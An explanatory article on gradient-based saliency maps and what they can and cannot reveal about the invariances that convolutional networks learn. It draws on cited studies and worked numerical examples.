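# What gradient-based saliency methods reveal about learned invariances in neural networks

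## Units, invariance and gradients

A saliency map is an image that shows how strongly a neural network's output would react to a small change in each input pixel. People compute these maps mostly to find out which parts of a picture a classification depended on. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves the output the same. For example, if a network gives a photograph of a dog the same score after the dog moves a few pixels to the left, the network is invariant to that shift. Networks learn many invariances without anyone specifying them, so researchers have to infer them from the trained network. Saliency maps take little computation and work on almost any network, but it is less clear whether they can reveal invariances, because they show which changes affect the output rather than which ones don't.

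### What a unit computes

An image enters a network as a list of numbers, x, with one number for each colour channel of each pixel. A *unit* is any single number that the network computes from x, such as a hidden neuron, one position in an internal map, or the score for one class. Its value, f(x), is also called its response or activation. Once training has set the network's weights, f is a fixed but often very complicated function from images to numbers.

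Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, build f by repeating a few simple operations in layers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe the standard design in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image and takes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. The result is a *feature map*, with high values where the image resembles the filter. A function called ReLU then sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Some layers also apply max pooling, which replaces each small neighbourhood of the map with its largest value. The next layer takes the resulting maps as input.

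In the eight-layer network that Zeiler and Fergus studied, the first layer applied 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to a 224 by 224 image, moving each filter two pixels at a time. It then took the maximum over 3 by 3 regions, which left 96 maps of 55 by 55. Four more convolutional layers followed, then layers that combine all positions, and finally the class scores, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. Each unit depends only on a patch of the image, called its *receptive field*, which is small near the bottom of the network and larger higher up.

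A row of three pixels is enough to show how a filter, ReLU and max pooling work together. The filter subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour, so it responds to a step from bright to dark. On the pixels (3, 1, 1) it gives 2 at the first position and 0 at the second. ReLU changes neither, and max pooling returns 2. If the step moves one pixel to the right, to (3, 3, 1), the filter gives 0 and 2, and the pooled response is still 2. On the reversed step (1, 1, 3) the filter gives 0 and −2, ReLU changes the −2 to 0, and the pooled response is 0. The unit therefore distinguishes bright-to-dark steps from dark-to-bright ones, and its response is the same wherever the step falls.

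### Backpropagation to the pixels

The gradient of a unit at a given image is the list of partial derivatives of its response, ∂f/∂x for every pixel x. It points in the direction in which a small change to the image would raise the response fastest. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, also computes this gradient. In training, the algorithm computes the derivatives of an error measure with respect to the weights. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that to get a saliency map, one keeps the weights fixed and carries the derivative back to the input image.

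The backward pass starts with a 1 at the chosen unit and applies one rule per operation. At a convolution, it convolves the incoming derivatives with the flipped filter. At a ReLU, it passes the derivative through where the forward-pass input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. At max pooling, it sends the derivative to the position that held the maximum and zero to the others. One pass yields the derivatives for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channels at each pixel, so their map gives each pixel a magnitude but no sign.

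For the three-pixel unit, these rules give a gradient of (1, −1, 0) at the image (3, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1) at (3, 3, 1). The response is 2 for both images, but the gradient moves with the edge. The gradient describes the unit's behavior only near the image where it is computed. At (3, 1, 1), the third pixel has a derivative of zero, and lowering it has no effect until it reaches −1. (Pixel values can be negative because networks usually take images with the average subtracted.) Below −1, the second filter position gives the maximum and the response rises.

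### Selectivity and invariance

Much of the vocabulary for what a unit responds to comes from neuroscience. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from single cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. They classed 233 of 303 cells as *simple* and the other 70 as *complex*. A typical simple cell had a narrow strip where light excited it, flanked by strips where light inhibited it, and it responded best to a slit of light that just covered the central strip. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response sharply, and so did moving it slightly sideways. Complex cells were just as selective for orientation but tolerated much larger changes in position. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere across a region about 16 degrees of visual angle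 long, though the strength of its response varied somewhat with the edge's position.

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) uses simple mathematical models of simple and complex cells to explain why invariance matters. The model simple cell is a linear filter followed by a threshold such as ReLU. Its filter is a Gabor patch, a set of parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. The position of the stripes within the patch is their *phase*, and the simple cell responds only near one phase. The energy model of a complex cell takes two Gabor filters whose stripes lie a quarter of a cycle apart, squares their outputs and adds them. A striped stimulus with phase φ produces A cos φ in one filter and A sin φ in the other, so the squares add up to A² whatever φ is. A still depends on the orientation and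 width of the stripes.

A unit is *selective* for the input changes it responds to and *invariant* to those it doesn't. A unit that returned the same number for every image would be invariant to everything but useless. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) therefore built selectivity into their measure in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. They counted a unit as firing when its response exceeded a threshold, which they set so that about 1% of random inputs would make it fire. They then took inputs that drove the unit close to its maximum, transformed them, for instance by rotation, and measured the fraction that still made it fire. The score is that fraction divided by the firing rate for random inputs. A unit that always fires would score 1, while a unit that fires for every transformed input but only 1% of random inputs would score 100.

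The energy model's invariance is *exact*, which is rare. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell pools many simple cells with different phases. The pooled response still varies with phase, but in the version that Cadena and colleagues simulated it stayed above 80% of its maximum at every phase. An *approximate* invariance needs a cut-off, whose choice is partly a matter of taste. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, also used 80% for quadratic functions learned from windows moving over natural images. For one unit, they started at the image that drove it hardest and moved to another at right angles to it in pixel space, keeping the image's norm fixed. Along the direction that slid the stripes sideways, 99.6% of the response remained after the full 90 degrees. Along a direction that changed the stripes'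 orientation, the response fell below 80% after 55 degrees.

Invariances differ in how far they extend as well as in how exact they are. A *local* invariance concerns small changes around one image, while a *global* one covers images that lie far apart, such as stripes at every phase or a dog in every pose. Derivatives are local by construction, and Berkes and Wiskott state that their definition of invariance applies only in a small neighbourhood. Most attempts to map the invariances of artificial networks have also been local, according to *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025).

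Some invariance comes from the architecture, before any training. Convolution alone is equivariant rather than invariant. When the image shifts, the feature map shifts with it, so the value of a unit at a fixed position changes. Pooling adds some tolerance because, after a small shift, the same maximum often still lies inside the pooling window (Kainz, *Deep Learning*, lecture slides). But networks also skip positions in deeper layers, which undermines this tolerance. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) calculates the effect for InceptionResnetV2, whose deep layers keep only one position in 60 along each axis, so exact invariance can be expected for only 1 in 60², or 3,600, of the possible shifts. The common claim that convolutional networks are translation-invariant is therefore only loosely true.

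Comparing a trained network with a copy that has random weights shows what training adds. Cadena and colleagues did this for a fairly early layer of VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. For each of the layer's 256 feature maps, they looked for sets of images that differed as much as possible while all strongly exciting a unit. In the trained network, they could make the images at least twice as far apart, and in some cases 100 times, before the response fell on average below 90% of its maximum. Units with random weights were substantially less invariant, so the architecture alone does not explain the result. In earlier networks trained without labels, however, Goodfellow and colleagues found that stacks of plain autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input and have no pooling, gained only modest invariance from layer to layer, while a network with built-in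 pooling gained a great deal.

Papers on saliency also use "invariance" for an unrelated property of the explanation method. For example, a method may be called invariant if its saliency maps stay the same when someone adds a constant to every pixel and adjusts the first layer to cancel it. Here, "invariance" means a property of the network, which does not depend on the method used to look for it.

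### Preferred inputs and what they leave out

The most direct test for an invariance is to apply the transformation and measure how the network's response changes. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, scaled and rotated five images. Small transformations changed the features in the first layer dramatically and those in the seventh much less. The final output was stable under shifts and scaling but generally not under rotation, except for rotationally symmetric objects. Such tests work well for known transformations but, as Cadena and colleagues point out, cannot reveal invariances to transformations that nobody thought to try.

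*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced *activation maximisation*, which searches for the image that produces the strongest response from a unit, without requiring a guess in advance about what the unit responds to. It maximises the unit's response f(x) over all images x with a fixed norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values). Without such a limit, increasing the contrast could raise many units' responses indefinitely. The search begins with random pixels, computes the gradient of the unit's response with respect to them, takes a step along it, rescales the image to the average norm of the dataset, and repeats until the response stops growing. The final image is the unit's *preferred input*, also known as its optimal stimulus or most exciting image. For a linear filter, the preferred input is the filter itself.

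Erhan and colleagues ran this search on two kinds of network that learn without labels, using handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 by 12. They started from nine different random images, and most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. They had not expected this, because a unit in the third layer is a highly irregular function of its input and the search could have got stuck on any of many peaks. They took the agreement as a sign that the response has one dominant peak, and that displaying it characterises the unit well. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single maximum.

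Agreement between runs shows where a unit's response peaks, but not how flat the response is around that peak. The complex cell is the standard example. If its phase invariance were exact, runs from different starting points would end at different phases, and the scatter would reveal the invariance. But the pooling model's response ripples slightly with phase, so one phase is highest and the search tends to climb to it, even though every other phase gives at least 80% of the maximum response. When Cadena and colleagues ran six searches on such a model, four ended at the same strongest image. The output is then a single Gabor patch, which the method also returns for a simple cell. Erhan and colleagues remarked that some of their units had the characteristics of complex cells, but a single preferred pattern cannot establish that.

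Others drew the same conclusion. Zeiler and Fergus wrote that the optimal stimulus gives no information at all about a unit's invariances, which is slightly too strong given the case of exact invariance. Berkes and Wiskott had already called describing a unit by its optimal stimulus "at least incomplete", though they found such stimuli very informative in practice. They also saw a risk that the optimal stimulus is an artificial image, far from anything the unit normally receives. Visualisations improved in the sixteen years after Erhan's report, but the problem remained. Tausani and colleagues still start from the premise that a unit's most exciting images are only a few of the vast set that drive it strongly.

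The Stanford University project page *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* uses a unit's preferred input together with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the unit's response with respect to the pixels, to find directions in which the response falls off slowly. In studies of how networks train, "Hessian" often refers instead to the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights.

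## What a gradient can and cannot say about invariance

For a small enough change to the image, a unit's response is almost linear, however complicated the network is. Write g for the gradient at an image x, and δ for a change to that image. The first-order Taylor expansion is then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g · δ

where g · δ means multiplying the change in each pixel by that pixel's derivative and adding up the products. Simonyan and colleagues motivated their saliency maps with this formula. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters to the class score, and near a given image the gradient takes the place of the weights.

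To first order, the response stays the same whenever g · δ is zero, which means that δ is at right angles to the gradient. With N input values, there are N − 1 independent directions at right angles to the gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at almost any such image the gradient gives one direction of fastest change and the unit is locally invariant in the other 150,527.

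### The level set through an image

Berkes and Wiskott point out that these invariances are not an artefact of the linear approximation. Wherever the gradient is not zero, the implicit function theorem guarantees a surface of nearby inputs that give exactly the same response. This surface is part of the unit's level set and has N − 1 dimensions. The directions at right angles to the gradient are tangent to it at x, but the surface is usually curved, so a long straight step along one of them leaves the surface and changes the response.

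Berkes and Wiskott count N − 2 dimensions because they compare only images with the same norm. Those images form a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it, just as the surface of a ball is two-dimensional. Requiring the same response removes one more dimension. Each of their functions effectively received 50 numbers, so a 48-dimensional surface of inputs that produce the same response ran through almost every point.

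If a unit's preferred input is an isolated maximum on the sphere, the response falls in every direction from it and no strict invariance remains, just as the contour lines on a map of a hill shrink to a point at the summit. Berkes and Wiskott call it somewhat surprising that an optimal stimulus has no invariances while an ordinary one has many. The energy model of a complex cell is an exception, because its maximum is a ring of equally good stimuli, one for each phase, rather than an isolated point. For most units, though, Berkes and Wiskott concluded that strict invariance was not a useful concept, and they looked instead for the directions in which the response falls most slowly from its maximum. Finding these directions requires second derivatives.

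Their other reason was that most strict invariances mean nothing to a person. A unit may well be invariant to rotating the stimulus, but at the same image it is equally invariant to a vast number of changes that have no simple description. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, found this in neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. They used an image generator to find a picture that drove a neuron strongly, then measured the neuron's response to a two-dimensional family of pictures around it. For one neuron in the inferior temporal cortex, which preferred a reddish round object, the level set at 80% of the maximum ran almost exactly around the colour circle while the object kept roughly the same shape. That invariance is easy to describe, but many of the other level sets corresponded to changes that were hard to put into words.

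High dimensions also make a network approximately invariant to most small changes. A randomly chosen direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, with the cosine of the angle typically about 1/√N, or 1/388 for the 150,528 values above. A small random change therefore moves the response about 1/388 as much as an equally large change along the gradient. This is also true of an untrained network, so a weak reaction to random small changes is no evidence that a network has learned anything. An invariance is informative only if it concerns a particular change, such as a shift of the object. The gradient alone does not identify such a change, so the researcher has to specify one, for instance as the tangent direction of a shift, and compare it with the gradient.

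### Two units with the same gradient

A unit with three inputs illustrates how much a single gradient leaves undetermined. Let f = x1² + x2². If x1 and x2 are the outputs of the two Gabor filters in the energy model, f is the response of the complex cell, and x3 is an input that the cell ignores. At the input (3, 4, 7), the response is 9 + 16 = 25 and the gradient is (6, 8, 0). A saliency map would correctly show that x3 does not matter here and that x1 and x2 do, since changing either of them alone changes the response. But f depends only on the distance of (x1, x2) from the origin, so rotating that pair by any angle leaves the response at 25. The map does not show this invariance, which for the complex cell is the invariance to phase that defines it.

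The linear unit h = 6x1 + 8x2 has gradient (6, 8, 0) everywhere, so its saliency map at (3, 4, 7) is identical to that of f. But h and f have different invariances, because h stays the same along straight lines and f stays the same along circles.

| Input | f | Gradient of f | h | Gradient of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 7) | 25 | (6, 8, 0) | 50 | (6, 8, 0) |
| (−1, 7, 7) | 50 | (−2, 14, 0) | 50 | (6, 8, 0) |
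| (−4, 3, 7) | 25 | (−8, 6, 0) | 0 | (6, 8, 0) |

Moving (x1, x2) from (3, 4) to (−1, 7) leaves h at 50 but doubles f from 25 to 50. Rotating (3, 4) by 90 degrees to (−4, 3) leaves f at 25 but reduces h from 50 to 0. The same saliency map is therefore consistent with two different invariances, and which one a unit has depends on how it responds to inputs far from the image.

The units nearly agree for small steps because the line is tangent to the circle at (3, 4). A step of length t along the line changes f from 25 to 25 + t². After a step of 0.1, f is 25.01. After a step of 5, which leads to (−1, 7), it is 50.

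The gradients of f and h differ at the other two inputs, so the limitation comes from looking at only one image. The gradients at all images together determine a function up to an additive constant, and therefore determine all its invariances. Nobody can compute the gradient at every possible photograph, but comparing gradients at a few well-chosen images can distinguish f from h.

### Inputs that are salient because they cancel something

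In both units, a large derivative meant that the unit responded to that input. But an input can have a large derivative without carrying what the unit detects, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed with a very simple case in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

Suppose one sensor on the head records a brain signal s plus a distractor d, such as the heartbeat, so that x1 = s + d. Another sensor records only the distractor, so x2 = d. A linear unit with weights (1, −1) recovers the signal, since x1 − x2 = s. Its gradient is (1, −1) at every input. A saliency map would therefore show both inputs as equally important, although x2 contains none of the signal.

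With s = 2 and d = 5, the inputs are (7, 5) and the response is 2. If the distractor d grows to 9, the inputs become (11, 9) and the response is still 2. The unit is exactly invariant to the distractor because of the weight on x2. If that weight were zero, the responses would be 7 and 11. Input x2 is salient only because it cancels d, so high saliency can indicate an invariance.

Raising x2 alone by 1 lowers the response by 1, but in the recordings x2 never changes alone. Whenever the distractor changes x2, it changes x1 by the same amount. The unit is sensitive to each input separately but invariant to this combined change. A map with one value per pixel is poorly suited to showing this kind of invariance, because it involves several pixels changing together.

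Noise that the unit can only partly remove has a similar effect. Haufe and colleagues constructed two classes of data with two inputs, x1 and x2. The classes differed only in x1, and the noise in the two inputs was correlated. The class label had a correlation of 0.83 with x1 and 0.04 with x2. The output of the best possible linear classifier had a correlation of 0.92 with the label, but the classifier gave x2 twice the weight of x1, even though x2 on its own carried no information about the class.

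In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) applied the argument to neural networks. They observed that in the linear case, the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. If x2 contained the distractor at only half its strength, for example, the unit would need weights of (1, −2) to cancel it, making x2 the most salient input even though it carried no signal. They also noted that people often describe a network's layers as adding more and more invariances, and that cancelling a distractor is one way to add an invariance.

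Kindermans and colleagues tested whether large networks work like this, using VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. For each neuron, they took a candidate for the direction in which the signal varies and used it to estimate the signal. They then subtracted that estimate from the neuron's input and measured how well a linear formula could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. If the direction is right, the prediction should be poor. The neuron's own weights did reasonably well as the direction in the first layer, removing some of the information about the output, but in higher layers they were not much better than random directions. Directions estimated from the data removed far more of this information throughout the network.

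This is good evidence that the weights of a deep network do not point along the signal. It is less direct evidence about saliency maps, because the experiment examined the weights between a neuron and the layer just below it, not the gradient carried all the way back to the pixels. It also does not identify which bright pixels in a given map cancel something, which requires the data as well as the network. Haufe and colleagues distinguish the *filter*, the weights a linear unit uses to extract its output, from the *pattern*, which shows how strongly that output appears in each input. For a single output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and the output. In the heartbeat example, if s and d are independent, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). The two coincide only under special conditions, for instance when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally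 variable. Photographs do not meet that condition, because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

### Zeros in the gradient

A derivative of zero in a saliency map suggests invariance but does not establish it. In the unit f = x1² + x2², the derivative with respect to x3 is zero because f ignores x3, but we know this only because we have the formula. A saliency map gives the derivative at one image, and a zero there has several possible causes.

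Saturation can make a gradient zero even when the response depends on the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although lowering x to 0 would lower the response from 1 to 0. Saturation is more misleading with several inputs, as in 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at the point (1, 1). Both derivatives are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the response at 1 because the other input is still 1, but setting both to 0 lowers the response to 0. Sigmoid and tanh also flatten out for large inputs, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) notes that such saturation is common in recurrent networks. That paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on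 a reference input, so information can pass through a unit whose gradient is zero.

An inactive ReLU has the same effect at the other end of its range. The unit ReLU(x1 − 5) returns 0 at x1 = 3, and its derivatives with respect to all inputs are zero until x1 exceeds 5. Its level set there has N dimensions rather than N − 1, since a small change in any direction keeps the response at 0. In a narrow sense the unit is invariant to everything, but only because it is inactive. Inside a network, an inactive unit blocks only the paths that run through it. A pixel's derivative is zero if all of its paths are blocked or if the contributions along different paths cancel.

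In flat regions like these, a zero gradient correctly indicates that small changes leave the response unchanged, but larger changes may still alter it. At a maximum, a zero gradient is misleading even for small changes. The function 25 − (x1 − 3)² − (x2 − 4)² has a gradient of (0, 0) at its peak, (3, 4), but a step from there in any direction lowers the response. A step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.01. At a minimum, the gradient is also zero, but a step in any direction raises the response.

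Preferred inputs are a slightly different case, because researchers usually search for them among images of a fixed norm, which form a sphere. Berkes and Wiskott derive that the gradient at such a maximum is a multiple of the input itself. Its component along the sphere is zero, and the remainder points straight outwards, towards the same image with more contrast. A saliency map at a preferred input is therefore a rescaled copy of that input (without its signs, if one takes absolute values) and contains no new information about invariance.

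One way to tell these cases apart is to look at second derivatives. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for finding which input words influenced a language model's next word. It starts from the fact that a partial derivative can be zero even though a finite change in that input alters the output. Second derivatives help identify a maximum, since they are negative there and zero on a plateau, but they do not help much with saturation. The paper gives the example of log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth version of ReLU that is almost flat when z is very negative. Its value rises from nearly 0 at z = −10 to 2.1 at z = 2, but at z = −10 its slope and second derivative are both about 0.00005, so the second derivative is no better than the slope at predicting the rise. For an ordinary ReLU that is switched off, both are exactly zero.

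Sundararajan and colleagues instead average each pixel's derivative along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. Their method, *integrated gradients*, then multiplies this average by the total change in that pixel. In their saturated example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is how much the response changed. In general, the values for all pixels add up to the difference in response between the image and the baseline.

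Integrated gradients always assign zero to an input that the network ignores, but a value of zero does not prove that the network ignores the input. For example, the function x(2 − x) is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients assign the input x = 2 a value of zero because the rise and the fall cancel. The method measures how much each input contributes to the change in response from the baseline, and an input can contribute nothing to that change even when the unit is not invariant to it.

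### Comparing the gradients of an image and its transformed copy

If someone has a particular transformation in mind, two gradients reveal considerably more than one. Suppose that a unit is invariant to a transformation T, such as a mirror flip, so that f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives, by the chain rule,

Tᵀ ∇f(Tx) = ∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient at x, and Tᵀ is the transpose of the matrix that carries out the flip. A flip only moves pixels to new positions. Its matrix is therefore *orthogonal*, which means that it preserves lengths and angles and that its transpose undoes it. Multiplying both sides by T then gives

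∇f(Tx) = T ∇f(x)

If a unit is invariant to flipping, its gradient at the flipped image must be the flipped gradient, so the saliency map flips with the image. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, prove this for any group of orthogonal transformations, including 90-degree rotations and shifts in which pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other. The rule is different for transformations that aren't orthogonal, such as doubling an image's contrast. A unit that ignores contrast has a gradient half as large at the doubled image.

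The rule distinguishes the two units that had the same gradient at (3, 4, 7). Let T swap x1 and x2. At the swapped input (4, 3, 7), the gradient of f is (8, 6, 0), which is the old gradient with its first two entries swapped, as the rule requires for a unit that is invariant to the swap. The gradient of h is still (6, 8, 0), so h cannot be invariant to the swap. Its response falls from 50 to 48.

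A mismatch therefore rules out the invariance for at least some images near x, but a match is weaker evidence. Suppose the gradients match at every image, and let D(x) = f(Tx) − f(x) be the difference that the transformation makes. The gradient of D is Tᵀ∇f(Tx) − ∇f(x). Since ∇f(Tx) = T∇f(x), the first term is TᵀT∇f(x) = ∇f(x), so the gradient of D is zero everywhere. D is therefore a constant c, and f(Tx) = f(x) + c.

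The constant matters for some transformations. A unit that averages all the pixels has the same gradient at a photograph and at a uniformly brighter copy, yet it responds more to the copy, always by the same amount. For a flip, the constant must be zero, because flipping twice restores the original image and so f(x) = f(x) + 2c. This argument requires the gradients to match at every image, but in practice one can check only a sample. Even small mismatches can add up to a considerable difference in response over a long distance between images. Comparing f(Tx) with f(x) directly is therefore also worthwhile, and takes two forward passes. The gradients then show whether the agreement extends to small changes around both images.

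All of this applies to the signed gradient, but many published saliency maps show absolute values. If a unit is invariant to a flip, its absolute map also flips with the image, so a mismatch is still evidence against invariance. However, a match is weaker evidence of invariance than it is with signed gradients. The unit x1 − x2 from the heartbeat example outputs 2 for (7, 5) and −2 for the swapped input (5, 7), so it is not invariant to the swap. Its signed gradient is (1, −1) at both inputs, and the comparison correctly fails because the swapped gradient would be (−1, 1). Its absolute map is (1, 1) at both inputs, which stays the same when swapped, so the comparison succeeds even though the unit is not invariant. An edge detector that responds positively to bright-to-dark edges and negatively to dark-to-bright ones would also pass the comparison of absolute maps.

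Taking absolute values also removes information from a single map. The signed gradient (1, −1) implies that raising both inputs equally leaves the response unchanged. The unit x1 + x2 has the same absolute map, but its response increases when both inputs rise and is unchanged when one rises and the other falls by the same amount.

In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison on small, trained five-layer networks. They used handwritten digits, either rotated by multiples of 90 degrees or shifted sideways in three steps, with pixels re-entering on the other side. They left out the digit 9 because a rotated 9 looks like a 6. Some networks had the invariance built in, through weights shared between the transformed versions of the input. Others had to learn it from transformed training examples (data augmentation).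 In a further set, training also penalised any change in the class scores when the digit was transformed. For each network, they computed saliency maps for an image and its transformed copies, turned or shifted the maps back, and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern.

| Transformation | Network | Accuracy | Change in class scores (squared distance) | Similarity of maps |
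|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | Data augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotation | Penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Shift | Built-in invariance | 96.6% | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Shift | Data augmentation | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shift | Penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The networks trained with data augmentation were almost as accurate as those with built-in invariance, but their maps did not rotate with the digit. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that these networks learned a separate set of features for each orientation. The class scores support this conclusion because they changed substantially under rotation, even though the predicted class usually stayed correct. A network's decisions can therefore be nearly invariant even when its scores are not, and a gradient of the scores may not show that the decisions are invariant.

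The similarity of 0.17 probably overstates the difference, though. Moskalev and colleagues took the absolute values of integrated gradients rather than plain gradients, discarded everything below 90% of the maximum and blurred the result slightly. Using integrated gradients is sound, because Crabbé and van der Schaar show that they obey the same rule as plain gradients if the transformation only rearranges pixels and leaves the baseline unchanged. But the cut-off leaves only the few strongest pixels, and a small change in their ranking can move the whole map.

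Moskalev and colleagues adjusted the strength of the penalty until the similarity reached at least 0.95, so that figure for the penalised networks is not an independent result either. These networks also became less sensitive to all changes, not just rotations or shifts, which may explain their lower accuracy. Cosine similarity compares only the patterns of two maps and ignores their size, so it cannot detect this loss of sensitivity.

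## Gradient maps of class scores

Comparing an image with a transformed copy requires choosing a transformation first. Most people who use saliency maps skip that step and compute a single map of one class score for one photograph, then look at where it is bright. Simonyan and colleagues brought this practice to large image classifiers in 2013. Later experiments tested such maps on images where the researchers had decided in advance which part mattered.

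### From class score to map

The 2013 network learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes from the 1.2 million labelled images of that year's ImageNet competition. Simonyan and colleagues used it to compute maps in which each pixel's value is the largest absolute derivative of a class score across the three colour channels, so derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 give a value of 0.5. Their published maps average the results for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph. Bright pixels are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most, and the researchers expected them to lie on the object.

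Gradient maps are computed from the class score, S_c for class c, rather than the softmax probability, which is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k. Simonyan and colleagues used the score to generate the synthetic class images described below because a search for an image with a high probability can succeed by lowering the scores of other classes, without adding anything that resembles class c. They also tried the probability, but the resulting images were not visually striking.

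The choice matters for invariance too. With two classes, the gradient of the probability P of the first class is

∇P = P(1 − P)(∇S₁ − ∇S₂)

A change that raises both scores equally leaves the probability P the same, so P can be invariant to a change that affects the score. If P is 0.999, the factor P(1 − P) in its gradient is about 0.001, so the map of P is almost blank whatever the network depends on. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) found nearly blank gradient maps for the handwritten zeros that a small network classified most confidently, and traced them to saturation in the final layer. The integrated gradients maps for the same digits were not blank.

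### Finding the object

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects. Because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a face, they used it as a seed for GraphCut, an algorithm that divides an image into foreground and background by colour. They took the foreground colours from pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency and the background colours from pixels below the 30% quantile. They then treated the largest connected piece of foreground as the object and used a box around it as the predicted location. They repeated this for the network's five most likely classes.

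In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, the method had a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner, which was trained on images with boxes drawn around the objects, had 29.9%. The group that entered the gradient method had also competed the year before, with a system trained on boxes, and had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset. The gradient method's network was trained on class labels without boxes, so its gradients must carry some information about where the object is. It is harder to tell how much, because the colour segmentation fills in most of the object.

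This is evidence about selectivity. Bright pixels on a dog mean that changing any one of them would change the score. Moving the dog sideways changes thousands of pixels at once, and the score may rise, fall or stay the same depending on how their effects add up. The map can't be used to calculate that sum because it omits the sign of each effect. The method found objects in many different places, so the bright region evidently tends to follow the object. This is expected if the score is invariant to position, but it could happen equally well in a network whose score halved whenever the object left the centre.

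### Images of a class

The same paper also applied activation maximisation to class scores. Instead of fixing the norm of the image, as Erhan and colleagues had done, Simonyan and colleagues searched for an image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where λ sets the penalty for large pixel values. The search started from an all-zero image, and they added the average training image at the end. Unlike a saliency map, the result does not depend on any particular photograph. Simonyan and colleagues noted that a single one of these images captured several different aspects of how a class looks.

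Such a mixture is an unreliable guide to the variations that the network tolerates, because it also depends on how the network combines its responses. Suppose that a is the response to a dog's head on the left and b the response to one on the right. If the class score is a + b, the search produces a picture with two heads, and a single head scores the same on either side, so the mixture does reflect an invariance. If the score is the larger of a and b, the network has the same invariance, but the image shows only one head because a second adds nothing to the score and the penalty removes it. If the score is the smaller of a and b, the search produces two heads even though a single head scores zero, so the mixture appears without the invariance.

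### A block that carries no label information

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels a network can do without. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a dataset that largely avoids this problem. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The *signal block* contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The *null block* contains the same square pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the class. The order of the blocks is random, and each is equally likely to be on top.

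Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with 18 layers) and a simpler fully connected network. They trained one version of each in the standard way and another by *adversarial training*, which alters the training images, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible. All four networks reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting every pixel of the null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks' decisions were invariant to removing the pattern.

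The gradient maps of the standard networks did not show this, because they highlighted the null block as well as the digit. The maps of the adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block. Shah and colleagues also plotted the share of the strongest pixels that fell in the null block, which was much larger for the standard networks. The pattern was the same for 2 against 4, for 3 against 7 and for all ten digits.

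They attribute this to *feature leakage*, in which the map of one image also highlights places where the informative feature appears in other images. To test this, they trained standard networks on images with the digit always on top, and the resulting maps did not highlight the null block. The leakage was not left over from the random initial weights, since gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

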